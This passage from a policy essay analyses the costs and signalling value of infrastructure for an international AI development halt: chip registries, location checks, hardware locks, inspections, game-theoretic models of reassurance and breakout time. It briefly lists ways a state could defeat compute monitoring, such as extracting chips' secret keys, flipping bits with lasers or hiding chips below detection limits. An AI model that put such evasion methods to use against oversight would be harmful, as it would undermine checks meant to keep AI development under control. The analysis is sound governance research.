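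| Inspections | $2.5 million a year per million chips (Grunewald) | Recurring | Data centre owners and other importers |
| Supervising inspectors | 6–14 staff (Grunewald), or $1.4–3.4 million a year at CBO's rate | Recurring | Treasury |
| CAISI | At least $84 million a year (IFP) | Recurring | Treasury |
| Hardware for testing prototypes | Tens of millions (IFP) | One-off, partly recoverable | AI and cloud companies through donated equipment; charities |
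| Verifiable data centre | None; RAND's secure one would cost $37–345 million | One-off, partly recoverable | Undecided: mainly industry and charities under IFP's plan |

Apart from CAISI, the treasury would pay for rather little of this halt infrastructure. Under Grunewald's scheme, importers would pay the inspectors, and under IFP's plan, companies would donate much of the test hardware and charities would fund prizes for researchers.

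Official estimates can also leave out costs to companies. US law counts some costs to business as "mandates", which CBO must compare with a threshold of $214 million a year. But exporters of advanced chips already need a licence, and the government has no obligation to grant one. New licence conditions therefore do not count as mandates, even if meeting them is expensive. CBO found only one private mandate in the Chip Security Act, a requirement that some other companies supply information on request, and expects it to cost less than the threshold.

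### Compared with spending on AI

Five technology companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If we take the highest figure in each row of the table and assume ten million chips to inspect and $90 million for test hardware, the first year would cost about $560 million, including about $435 million for one-off purchases. This is 0.07 per cent of $828 billion, or about six hours of the five companies' planned spending. Weekly rather than six-monthly detection would roughly double the total, to about half a day's spending.

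The $828 billion includes spending on more than AI data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives a figure of $720 billion to $740 billion for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone, which covers all of their capital spending. If only half of the $828 billion went on AI data centres, the $560 million would still be only about 0.14 per cent of that half. Between July and October, Microsoft cut its own forecast by $5 billion, nearly nine times the $560 million, because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

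The $560 million excludes hardware locks, for which there is no cost estimate. If locks added 1 per cent to the price of each chip, fitting them to ten million new chips would cost $5 billion and raise the total about tenfold. That total would still be less than 1 per cent of the five companies' annual spending. Cost is unlikely to prevent a rich country from building halt infrastructure.

### Costs that no budget shows

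Chipmakers may lose sales if foreign customers distrust chips that report their location or that someone else can switch off. Transformer describes this as NVIDIA's main worry, and notes that buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Huawei's chips are still far behind in quality and quantity. Transformer doesn't estimate the lost sales, but at $50,000 a chip, even 20,000 would cost $1 billion, more than everything priced in the table combined.

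Location checks might also increase sales. Without them, the United States has tried to stop smuggling with broad export restrictions, which by 2025 covered all but 18 countries, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. These restrictions make American companies less competitive and push buyers towards other suppliers. If an exporter could prove where its chips were, the government could safely allow more sales. The chip shortage also limits the damage for now, because a chipmaker that loses one customer can probably sell to another. A lasting shift to Chinese suppliers would be more serious and would leave more of the world's chips outside any American system of control.

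Inspections can also expose secrets. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that governments fear revealing weaknesses in their military or industrial systems, while companies fear that competitors will learn the ideas behind their success. An inspector who comes to count chips may notice how a company has connected them, and that disclosure can't be undone. The $3,000 price of an inspection does not include the value of this information.

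Governments can reduce this exposure by spending more on technology that checks private data and reveals only whether the owner broke a rule. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version in which each party kept its data private. Harack thinks hardware already on sale is probably good enough for ordinary commercial models, but he would not trust it with state secrets because its makers did not design it to resist a major power's intelligence services.

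Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that does not yet exist. This is cheaper but exposes more secrets. Harack and colleagues expect early research and policy work to make future verification cheaper and more secure. They are much less hopeful about verifying AI in weapons and other mobile military devices, where they think political objections would be severe however good the technology became.

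Finally, building the capacity would use some of ministers' and legislators' limited time and political goodwill, and chip companies oppose some of the tools. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Transformer that the White House had moved towards protecting American chipmakers' market share, so an official who pushed for location checks might have to argue with colleagues as well as with NVIDIA. The gap between what the administration requested for CAISI and what IFP wants is $57 million, which the five technology companies spend in less than 40 minutes. If the government has not closed that gap, the likely reason is that other things have mattered more to the people who set the budget.

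### Net cost

Much halt infrastructure would be useful even if no country ever paused. Its net cost is what remains after subtracting those other benefits:

net cost = total cost − benefits that arrive without a pause

IFP chose its 23 recommendations using five criteria intended to keep their net cost low. A measure should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should not put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. It should also be cheap or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates AI research and the feared risks never appear. Policy analysts often call measures that meet this last criterion "low-regret", because a government that adopts them loses little if it is wrong about the danger.

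A US government that cared only about keeping its lead over China would have good reason to build a chip registry and a location network, because smuggling is widespread. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, and Grunewald values the trade in billions of dollars. Avellar and Grunewald recommend starting with export controls because the tools would be useful immediately and officials could test them before any international agreement relied on them.

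Verification technology may have commercial value too. Harack suggests that customers would pay for proof that an AI company had deleted their data or was running the model it advertised. A company might also use one system to show that it complies with several countries' laws, which would reduce its legal costs. If these markets develop, private companies may pay for part of the research.

Low-regret measures are easier to adopt. A senator who thinks warnings about AI are exaggerated can still vote for a chip registry to catch smugglers. But a state that never intended to pause would want the registry for the same reason, so building it tells a rival little about whether the state would pause.

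Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government spends $500 million on a system of registries, location checks and locks, and values the resulting reduction in smuggling at $450 million. The net cost is $50 million, and at most that amount can count as a signal, leaving aside whether a cost of any size would reveal what the government intends. The other $450 million is an ordinary purchase of better export enforcement. A rival that looked only at the budget would mistake the full $500 million for a sacrifice.

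That $50 million net cost is also hard for the rival to measure, because it depends on how much the government values keeping chips away from China, and outsiders can only guess at that. The net cost falls to $5 million if the rival estimates the benefit 10 per cent higher, at $495 million, and rises to $95 million if it estimates 10 per cent lower, at $405 million. Because the benefit nearly equals the cost, this small difference in estimates changes the apparent net cost by a factor of 19. If the benefit exceeds $500 million, the net cost is negative, and the government would have built the system for its own gain.

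The calculation also assumes that the government must build the whole system or none of it. Suppose it could build the parts separately. Tracking exported chips costs $400 million and produces the entire $450 million benefit, while fitting locks to chips at home costs $100 million and does nothing against smuggling. A government that only wanted to stop smuggling would build just the tracking system and gain $50 million. Adding the locks would turn that gain into a $50 million loss. The signal is then worth up to the $100 million difference, all of which comes from the locks.

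## When spending reveals intent and when it does not

Even if a rival knew the exact net cost of halt infrastructure, it would still have to work out which type of state would pay it. That depends on whether each type would gain more from being believed than building would cost it. A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the comparison.

### The game

A state knows whether it is a pausing state, which will slow its AI programme if its rival does, or a racing state, which will carry on and pull ahead. It chooses whether to build the means to halt AI, at a net cost of *k*. The rival sees what the state has built but not its type, and decides whether to slow its own programme.

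Suppose the rival gains 4 if both sides slow down, loses 6 if it slows down alone, and gains nothing if it keeps going. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, gives a general rule for a state deciding whether to cooperate with a partner that may be unreliable. It should cooperate if

p > d / (b + d)

where p is the chance that the partner is reliable, b is the benefit of cooperation and d is the loss if the partner cheats. Here the threshold is 6 / (4 + 6), or 60 per cent. A rival that starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that it faces a pausing state will not slow down unless something doubles that estimate.

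If the rival does slow down, the pausing state gains 10 and the racing state gains 15. The racing state gains more because it also wins a lead. When both types pay the same cost, only the pausing state builds if

racing state's gain < k ≤ pausing state's gain

With these numbers, k would have to be more than 15 and no more than 10, which is impossible.

| Cost of building | Pausing state's net gain if believed | Racing state's net gain if believed | Who builds |
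|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for both | 2 | 7 | Both |
| 12 for both | −2 | 3 | Only the racing state |
| 16 for both | −6 | −1 | Neither |
| 8 for both, plus a loss of 9 for the racing state | 2 | −2 | Only the pausing state |

The table shows who would build if building were enough to convince the rival. But the rival can also work out that both types would build at a cost of 8, so its estimate stays at 30 per cent and it keeps going. Neither type gains anything for its 8, so a government that foresaw this would not build just to send the signal.

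At a cost of 12, only the racing state builds, so building reveals an intent to race rather than to pause. A rival that understood the incentives would take a new registry as a warning, and the racing state would then have no reason to build either. Raising the cost makes the signal worse before it stops both states from building, because the pausing state drops out first.

Now suppose the tools would expose work that the racing state is already doing in secret, and that it would lose 9 from this exposure. If building the tools costs 8, the racing state would lose 17 to gain 15, so it does not build. The pausing state has nothing to expose and still comes out 2 ahead by building. When the rival sees the infrastructure, it therefore raises its estimate from 30 per cent to 100 and slows down.

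An extra loss smaller than 9 would also work, as long as it exceeds 5, the difference between the two states' gains. A reducible cost could have the same effect. Suppose that building costs 16, but a state that later honours a halt recovers 7. The pausing state pays a net 9 and builds. A racing state that kept racing would pay the full 16. It could recover the 7 by honouring the halt, but then the rival would have nothing to fear from it.

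The total cost of a programme therefore matters less than how much more it would burden a state that intends to race than one willing to pause. A rival would learn nothing from a $10 billion programme that burdened both equally, but it could learn a great deal from a $10 million programme that a racing state could not accept.

### Why the same spending can support a threat

The idea that spending shows sincerity comes mainly from the study of threats, where the sincere state has more to gain from being believed. Suppose two governments both say they would fight for a province. One gains 15 if its opponent backs off, and the other, which cares less about the province, gains 10. If mobilising troops costs 12, only the first will mobilise, and it is also the one that would really fight. A state that sincerely promises to pause has less to gain from being believed than an insincere one, so it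 will spend less to be believed.

In Fearon's model of threats, a defender and a challenger each know how much they value the thing in dispute, but not how much the other side values it. The defender chooses how large a signal to send. The challenger then decides whether to press its claim, and if it does, the defender fights or backs down. Fearon looked for the game's equilibria, where neither side could do better by changing its own plan.

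He found that, in equilibrium, leaders never bluff by paying for a signal, or staking their reputation on one, and then giving way when challenged. For tied hands, the reasoning is that a government that will fight loses nothing by making the strongest commitment it can, since it never expects to suffer the penalty for backing down. A half-hearted commitment therefore marks its sender as weak. To be believed, a bluffer would have to risk the full penalty, which is too dangerous.

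His other main result, the average advantage of tying hands over sinking costs, holds even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

Both results need care outside the model. Fearon noted that the logic ruling out bluffing does not seem to work in every real case, which he regarded as a puzzle. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing becomes possible again when one action both sinks costs and ties hands, as mobilisation does. Halt infrastructure could easily do both too, since it costs money now and may change what the government can do later. As for the advantage of tying hands, Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments in practice tend to avoid tying their hands because they value their freedom to choose.

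### Fearon's game turned round for AI

Patell and Guest adapted Fearon's game to a state that wants to show it will hold back. In their version, the United States is about to develop AI that would let it dominate other countries, and it is either restrained or aggressive. It first chooses how costly a signal to send. After seeing the signal, a rival decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If there is no war, the United States becomes dominant and chooses whether to exploit its position. Exploiting it is worth V to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one.

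A restrained state will accept a sunk cost of up to c, the cost of the war, to prevent that war. An aggressive state will accept up to c + V, because it avoids the same war and also gains V from exploiting its dominance. Any signal costly enough to deter the aggressive state from sending it is therefore too costly for the restrained one. If c is 10 and V is 5, the limits are 10 and 15, the same as the gains in the game above.

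The gap has the wrong sign however large the numbers are, because V is always positive. Patell and Guest reach the same result for installment costs. They also tried assuming that the aggressive state fears rivals will catch up if it leaves its dominance unused. Under that assumption, tied hands can separate the types, but sunk and installment costs still cannot, because a state that has paid them is still free to exploit its position. They find one small use for sunk costs, as a supplement to a public promise, since voters may be angrier about a broken promise if the government also wasted money on it.

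Their proof assumes that both types pay the same amount for the same signal. It is a strong argument against treating the size of a budget as evidence of good faith, but it does not cover a loss that falls mainly on the aggressive type, such as the loss from exposure in the game above.

### Future power and future governments

Patell and Guest describe two further difficulties. The *power shift problem* is that how a state behaves today may be a poor guide to how it will behave once AI has made it much stronger. Penalties can also lose their force, because a sum that looks ruinous now might be trivial if AI made the state's economy grow enormously.

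In the game, a racing state that expects to gain 15 from a successful deception can be deterred by an extra loss of 9. If it thought success would bring lasting dominance worth 100, the extra loss would have to exceed 90. Halt infrastructure might therefore be a convincing signal while advanced AI still looks distant or limited, but lose its effect as lasting dominance seems closer.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, describes a similar difficulty with rising powers. While it is still weak, a rising state has good reason to cooperate whatever its aims, because stronger states would otherwise punish it and cooperation gives it time to grow. The power shift that makes reassurance necessary therefore also gives hostile states a reason to act like friendly ones. In the early 2000s, American observers could see that China was mostly working within the existing international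 order. But they also knew that a hostile China would have done the same to avoid being contained, so they could learn little about its aims from its cooperation.

Patell and Guest call the risk that a government's aims will change the *type shift problem*. They calculate that even a rival that is sure today's government is restrained should start a preventive war when the chance of a later change exceeds c / V_B, where c is what the rival would lose by fighting and V_B is what it would lose if the other state dominated it. If these losses are 10 and 100, the limit is 10 per cent.

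The same calculation applies to a halt. In the game above, the rival slows down only if it is at least 60 per cent confident that the builder will not change its mind. If there were a 10 per cent chance each year of a government that preferred to race, the chance of getting through five years without one would be only 59 per cent. A rival that had to commit for five years at the start would refuse, even if it fully trusted the present government.

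Running costs give a rival fresh evidence each year that an inspection agency still has support, because the legislature has to renew the agency's budget. A sunk cost gives no such evidence, because an earlier government may have paid it. Renewal still has to be a greater burden on a state that intends to race than on one that intends to pause, or it won't help the rival tell them apart.

### From a promise about dominance to a halt

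The result about sunk costs largely applies to halt infrastructure too. A state that intends to race wants its rival to slow down at least as much as a state that intends to pause does, and the lead it would gain is another reason to spend money on winning the rival's trust. Changes of government are as much a problem for a halt as for any other long-term promise.

However, Patell and Guest assume in their model that one country will certainly gain a dominant position, and they explicitly set aside agreements not to develop AI that would give a country that position. A halt is meant to prevent anyone from reaching it, so a racing state would have to cheat for some time without being stopped before it had any dominance to exploit.

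Inspections can reduce how much a racing state expects to gain from deceiving its rival. Suppose inspectors would catch it 60 per cent of the time before it had gained anything. Its expected gain then falls from 15 to 6, below the pausing state's 10. If each state had to spend 8, the cost would exceed the racing state's expected gain but not the pausing state's. The spending could therefore reveal intent even if it cost both states the same, provided that cheating was already unlikely to succeed.

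In Martin's model of international institutions, reliable and unreliable states face the same entry cost, and the institution penalises members that break their commitments. If the penalty makes cheating worth less to an unreliable state than cooperation is worth to a reliable one, then at a moderate entry cost only reliable states join. At a lower cost unreliable states join too, at least some of the time, and at a higher cost nobody joins. A government therefore has to set the cost fairly precisely without knowing exactly what either type would gain.

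Martin is cautious about how strong such penalties are in practice, and cites research finding that members of military alliances break their commitments about a quarter of the time when war breaks out. Building early also raises the chance of catching a cheat only if the rival can see the results. A registry that the builder keeps private and staffs with its own officials might help it enforce a halt at home but would not make its own cheating any harder.

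The rival's alternatives differ as well. In Patell and Guest's game, the rival must either trust the United States or go to war before it is too late. A rival that doubts an AI halt can instead keep developing AI, or slow down and restart if the other side cheats. Being able to restart makes trust less risky by limiting the rival's loss to the ground it loses before it notices the cheating. If that reduced the loss from 6 to 2, the rival would need to be only 33 per cent confident in the halt, rather than 60 per cent. But it would have to notice quickly, and a country that can restart its AI programme quickly can also use that ability to cheat.

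In a halt, too, each side's intentions are hidden from the other, so a state that is willing to pause and builds the means to do so first may be facing a rival that intends to race. Patell and Guest did not study the case in which several countries reassure each other, leaving it for later research.

### Reassurance through small risks

An older line of work starts from the two-sided problem and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, described the model behind this result, in which two states choose to cooperate or cheat in each of two rounds.

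A benign state gets 2 when both sides cooperate and 1 when it cheats a partner that cooperates. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are reversed. Either type gets 0 if both sides cheat and −1 if it cooperates and the other cheats. Being cheated therefore hurts both types equally, but only the hostile type would rather cheat a cooperative partner than cooperate with it. A hostile state that cooperates in the first round gives up a chance to get the outcome it prefers.

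This separates hostile states from benign ones only if the first round matters enough that a hostile state would rather cheat immediately, but little enough that a benign state will take the risk. With these payoffs, if each side thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is benign, the first round must be between 0.6 and 1.5 times as important as the second. At 10 per cent, the range is 0.2 to 0.25. A suitable level always exists, as Kydd argued, but when trust is very low the states have to set the first round's importance almost exactly.

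Sceptics think that in practice cooperation is nearly always either too dangerous for a benign state or too easy to deter a hostile one from cooperating too. They call this the "Goldilocks problem". Kydd replied that the states can adjust the stakes. Yoder and Haynes tested the model in the laboratory, with mixed results.

A small pause would reveal intent better than building the equipment to enforce one. If two countries suspended one kind of large training run for three months, each would give up a chance to get ahead, and that loss would matter more to a racing state. A country gives up no such chance by building a registry. But building one at home also carries little of the risk that worries Kydd's benign states, because a rival can do little harm by failing to build its own. Halt infrastructure is therefore a fairly safe first step for a sincere government, but it is just as safe for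 an insincere one unless the tools interfere with its plans.

### What reassurance costs an honest state

Yoder argues that reassurance is harder than making a believable threat, partly because it is often too risky for honest states. Weapons bought to support a threat are useful if the state has to fight, but cutting an army to show peaceful intentions leaves the state weaker against everyone, including third countries that had no part in the dispute. Nearly all the main signals of reassurance that scholars have proposed, such as arms reductions, one-sided arms control and buying only defensive weapons, weaken the state in some similar way.

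Halt infrastructure can also make the state that builds it more vulnerable. Foreign inspectors may learn secrets, and a system that can stop a country's chips might attract saboteurs. Suppose that in the game this vulnerability lowers either type's payoff by 3, in addition to the 8 lost by building. The pausing state would then lose 11 to gain 10, so it would not build. The racing state would also be exposed and would not build either. The rival would see no infrastructure and could not tell whether it faced a racing state or a pausing state that found the tools too dangerous. A failure to build is therefore weak evidence of bad intentions.

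An honest state may also spend little because another state will pay. In Yoder's example, the United States in the late nineteenth century kept its own tariffs high while benefiting from the open trading order that Britain maintained. British officials found it hard to tell whether the Americans opposed that order or were only free-riding on it. A middle-sized country that sincerely wanted a halt might similarly leave chip inspections to Washington and Beijing.

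Tying hands should avoid these costs, but Yoder thinks it is harder to use for reassurance than for threats. Voters may punish a leader who threatens a foreign adversary and then backs down, but many would not mind if the leader gained an advantage by breaking a promise to that adversary. Allies might object to the broken promise, but not if the adversary was their enemy too.

A state in a dispute has reason to be honest about which issue it cares about most, because it wants concessions there, but a state trying to reassure a rival has reason to attribute anything alarming to a minor issue. For example, China's claims in the South China Sea might reflect an interest in natural resources, national identity, regional military power or control of shipping, and the United States would worry much more about the last two. With halt infrastructure, the doubt is about the friendly act itself. A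 rival may not know whether a chip registry has anything to do with a pause, because the same registry would help to catch smugglers.

Yoder argues that reassurance faces obstacles that threats do not, but he does not conclude that it is impossible. He claims that signals can still be useful when they are only partly believable.

### When a modest change of belief is enough

A partly believable signal could matter if the rival was already close to changing its mind. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AI can produce dominance at all, that the United States will get there, or that it would abuse its position. Suppose the rival puts the chances of these three things at 60, 50 and 40 per cent. Multiplied together, they give a 12 per cent chance of disaster, above the 10 per cent at which war becomes worthwhile in the earlier example. If a signal lowered the last estimate from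 40 per cent to 30, the total would fall to 9 per cent and the rival would hold back, even though it still saw a serious chance of American aggression. The reassurance might not have to last for ever if the rival expected to catch up.

For a halt, how much the rival's confidence has to change depends on where it starts. To go from 55 per cent to the required 60, it only has to believe that pausing states are about 1.2 times as likely to build as racing states. Starting from 30 per cent, it has to believe they are 3.5 times as likely. But if building costs both types 8, both build and the ratio is exactly 1, so even a rival one percentage point short of its threshold would have no reason to become more confident. The argument from modest changes lowers the standard a signal has to meet, but the signal still has to be at least somewhat harder for a racing state to send.

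A smaller loss from exposure would be enough for this. Suppose the loss is 5.5 rather than 9, so that the racing state loses 13.5 in all by building. It would still build if it were certain to be believed, since it would gain 15. Now imagine 100 possible states, 30 pausing and 70 racing. All the pausing states build, and so do 20 of the racing states. Of the 50 builders, 30 are pausing, so a rival that sees the infrastructure becomes 60 per cent confident that the state is pausing, which is exactly its threshold.

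Since the rival is undecided, it might slow down nine times out of ten. The racing state would then expect to gain 13.5, which just covers its costs, so it has no strong preference about building. The pausing state would expect to gain 9 at a cost of 8 and would build every time. Martin's model has a similar outcome when entry costs and trust are both low. The rival is sometimes deceived, but it cooperates far more often than it would without the signal.

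Building the means to halt AI doesn't reveal intent if it costs pausing and racing states only the same 8. If the rival slowed down rarely enough to discourage racing states from building, the pausing state would already have stopped.

The rival can also improve the signal by changing its own behaviour. Yoder suggests a limited hedge, in which the rival keeps up some opposition whatever the other side does, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending. A rival facing a halt might slow most of its AI work but keep a reserve programme. Suppose this reduced the racing state's gain from 15 to 7, because it could no longer win a decisive lead, but reduced the pausing state's gain only from 10 to 9. A signal that cost each type 8 would then separate them. The rival would have to keep the reserve even after the signal had persuaded it, because a racing state that expected the reserve to disappear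 would still expect to gain 15.

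## How a ready-made halt changes the incentive to use it

Once a government has built halt infrastructure, such as a registry, trained inspectors and a law specifying who may order a halt, it can stop AI development more easily. It may then halt in circumstances where it would earlier have carried on, even if its view of AI has not changed. A rival could therefore have good reason to expect a halt from a well-prepared state without having learned anything about that state's sincerity.

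### Preparations that change later choices

Slantchev similarly argues that mobilising troops makes fighting more attractive relative to giving way. He finds it hard to think of any military preparation that is purely a sunk cost, except perhaps exercises held far from the likely war zone.

In one of his numerical examples, a state holds territory that it values at 0.6, and a challenger values it at 0.5. The holder would lose 0.2 by going to war, on top of what it spends on troops. At the outset, the best it could expect from a war is a loss of 0.02, so it would rather hand over the territory and lose nothing. But if it first spends 0.37 on mobilising, giving way leaves it 0.37 down, while fighting leaves it at most 0.05 down. It has spent the 0.37 either way, but the troops are useful only if it fights. The challenger can see that the holder will now fight, and backs off.

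A registry is likewise worth more to a state that halts. But mobilised troops also make war worse for the challenger, whereas a registry at home doesn't make racing less attractive to a rival. Slantchev stresses that a believable threat does not bring peace unless it also makes fighting unpleasant enough for the opponent. When the holder in his example doesn't know how much the challenger wants the territory, it spends only 0.25. It is then too committed to back down but not strong enough to deter the challenger, and they go to war. Similarly, a state might make itself entirely willing to halt and still get no agreement because its rival prefers to race.

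Quek's bomb shelters are a closer match, since they don't affect who wins a war. He describes two ways a state can recover the cost of such a measure, besides prepaying part of a later bill. Acting early may reduce the total, as when mobilising today costs less than mobilising tomorrow. The government may also benefit politically if voters who disliked a tax for defence give it credit for foresight once war comes.

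Both could apply to a halt. Registering chips early should cost less than searching for them after they have spread. And if a halt became necessary, a government whose critics had called the preparations a waste would look wise. A registry also catches smugglers, so the clearest reducible costs are for things with little use outside a halt, such as teams trained to confirm that data centres have stayed switched off.

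Quek also tested whether people find such signals convincing. In 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults to judge a threat of war by an imaginary country, on a scale from 0 to 6. When the country would recover its costs by carrying out the threat, the average score rose from 3.11 for a costless signal to 4.04 for a cheap one and 4.95 for an expensive one. With sunk costs, only the expensive signal scored higher than the costless one. The finding that a cheap signal can work is encouraging for halt infrastructure, which is cheap by the standards of AI spending. But the participants were not officials, they were judging a threat rather than a promise of restraint, and in the case where the cheap signal worked, Quek told them that the country would get all its money back.

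### When a state would halt

A simple rule shows how preparation could change a decision. A state halts if

V > C + pD

where V is the value to it of a mutual halt, C is the cost of imposing the halt at home, p is the chance that the rival cheats unseen, and D is the loss if it does. Here p is the chance of being cheated, not the chance that a partner is reliable. Cheating that the state notices in time does not count towards p, because the state can then restart its own programme.

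Suppose V is 10 and D is 16. Without halt infrastructure, the state has to shut down whole data centres, including many that are doing harmless work, so C is 4. It also has little idea what its rival is doing, so p is 0.5. C + pD is then 12, which is more than V, so the state does not halt. If both sides have good tools, C falls to 2 and p to 0.2. C + pD is then 5.2, which is less than V, so the state halts.

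| Cost at home (C) | Chance of unseen cheating (p) | C + pD | Does the state halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 12 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | 10 | No, it only breaks even |
| 4 | 0.2 | 7.2 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5.2 | Yes |

With these numbers, better knowledge of the rival is enough by itself to get the state to agree to the halt. Cheaper enforcement at home is not, because the state would refuse whenever p was above 62.5 per cent, even if the halt cost nothing at home.

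A state's own tools lower its C but not its p. American registries and locks make a halt easier for the United States, but American officials can't use them to see what is happening in China. The tools could reassure Chinese officials that the United States isn't cheating, but only if those officials can check them.

Suppose both countries start with a C of 4 and a p of 0.5, and the United States builds its tools in private. Its total falls to 10, still too high for it to agree to a halt, and China's stays at 12. If the United States then lets Chinese inspectors check the tools, China's p falls to 0.2 and its total to 7.2. China would now agree to a mutual halt, but the United States would still hesitate until China opened its own sites. The country that builds first may therefore make its rival willing to halt before it is willing itself.

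Better checks can also make up for a lack of trust. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival is a racing state, and monitors would miss five out of seven attempts to cheat, p is 0.5. If they would miss only two out of seven, p is 0.2. That drop makes the state willing to halt, even though it has learned nothing new about its rival's intentions.

### How much has to exist beforehand

People who want a halt disagree about how good the checks must be before one begins. Some want to wait for mature monitoring hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) sets out their reasoning before arguing against it. In their view, governments would refuse monitoring devices that might leak their secrets, and devices that protect secrets are not yet robust. A determined state could make forbidden work look permitted, for instance by extracting its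 chips' secret keys or using lasers to flip bits inside them. Solving these problems might take years of research.

Speed is another reason to wait for better hardware. If a country could gain a decisive advantage by briefly breaking the rules, an agreement that only detected violations would be unstable, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Discovering the violation a month later would be too late. With near-real-time checks, a cheat would have to succeed within perhaps a few hours. Chips that refused to run forbidden work might prevent the violation altogether.

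Others would start with satellites, human inspectors and export records, and build the remaining verification tools during an interim deal. They expect a president to have only days to decide, as Kennedy did after learning of Soviet missiles in Cuba, and to rely on whatever tools exist. They also expect a deal to bring verification far more money and people than it has now, so they see little point in perfecting elaborate devices beforehand.

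AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Much of the evidence exists because most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could also question staff and use AI systems to search the records for violations. To find secret projects, they would compare chipmakers' sales with the chips each country had declared, and check satellite images and electricity use. AI Frontiers argues that this could support many years of delay, during which the two countries could develop better methods.

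Inspection on this scale would expose many secrets. AI Frontiers argues in reply that states can already steal most of them through hacking, bribery and staff moving between companies. This argument is more convincing for commercial laboratories than for military ones, which guard their work more closely. Under the rule, inspectors who reduce p from 0.5 to 0.2 leave a state with a C of 4 better off by 2.8 if it halts. The state would accept the inspectors if the harm from exposing its secrets were less than that.

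Hidden chips are a harder problem for the low-technology approach. *Is a pause enforceable* puts the limit of detection at roughly 10,000 H100s or their equivalent if the owner does not actively conceal them, and notes that concealment may raise it. At the speeds that MIRI's draft treaty assumes, 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day, and one a hundred times larger in about four months. If better methods kept cutting the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then two years from now 10,000 hidden chips could do what would take 90,000 today.

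Simple methods could support a halt to the largest training runs, but not one with limits as low as the draft treaty's. They would be enough as long as dangerous systems needed more chips than a state could hide.

The two sides largely agree on some of the work to do now, since sales records, satellite monitoring and inspection procedures would be useful under either plan. IFP recommends research on mature verification technology, but also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring other countries' compute without their help. Such monitoring could lower p before any agreement exists. The two sides disagree mainly about new chips. Waiting for a deal makes sense for work that money can speed up, but much less sense for redesigning chips and replacing the old ones, which would take years however many people worked on it.

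### Breakout time

How much these weaknesses matter depends on *breakout time*, the time a state that abandons a halt would need to reach a dangerous capability. The other side has to notice the violation and respond within that time. Negotiators used the same measure for the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

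Governments can partly choose the breakout time, which is how long a cheat would need to develop dangerous AI. Stopping AI development well short of the danger lengthens that time, as does limiting how many chips anyone may hold. If governments wait until AI is almost dangerous, they may have very little time to respond, and progress may be faster by then because AI systems help to build their successors.

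*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how the time to respond could shrink during a halt. In the main example, one country is six months behind the other and makes about four-fifths of its progress by absorbing the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. But both countries keep adding chips during a mutual pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Although the visible gap between the countries would not have changed, a secret programme that began after one year of the pause would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that began after two years would need only 5.7.

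As this time shrinks, each country has to pay for more monitoring. Under Gan's assumptions, a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating, because a country that is caught loses its advantage and faces a costly race. After 18.9 months, maintaining that chance costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring makes cooperation possible until month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

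Monitoring matters even more if the follower has as much compute as the leader. A follower six months behind could then catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement would be possible at the original cost of monitoring, though one could begin at half that cost.

The plan to build better tools during an interim deal depends on the deal lasting long enough. If chip-based controls take the two to five years that Scher and colleagues expected in 2025, a deal that lasted 18.9 months might collapse before the hardware was ready. Early research would help by making the hardware ready sooner and monitoring cheaper in the meantime.

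Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, even though in the same simulation a leader that waits for the scheduled end of a 36-month pause is overtaken but still reaches the most advanced stage first. The time to respond shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so an agreement that also capped each country's chips could largely prevent this, at least until better methods let a cheat do more with the same chips. Governments would need a reliable registry to enforce the cap.

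### Readiness as a reason to wait

One objection to building early is that readiness may replace pausing. A government that has paid for inspectors and a registry can tell worried voters that it has acted, while its companies continue as before. People who disagree about whether to slow down can all support preparation, as they did in the employees' letter of July 2026, and so avoid settling the question.

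Under the halting rule, the prospect of a lower C could postpone a halt that is already worthwhile. A state with a C of 4 and a p of 0.2 would gain 2.8 by halting today. If tools due next year will reduce C to 2, it would gain 4.8 by halting then, so it will wait unless it expects to lose more than 2 from a year's delay. But if p is 0.5, the state would not halt today anyway, so the preparations do not delay a halt. The objection therefore applies mainly to governments that are already close to halting, and few seem to be.

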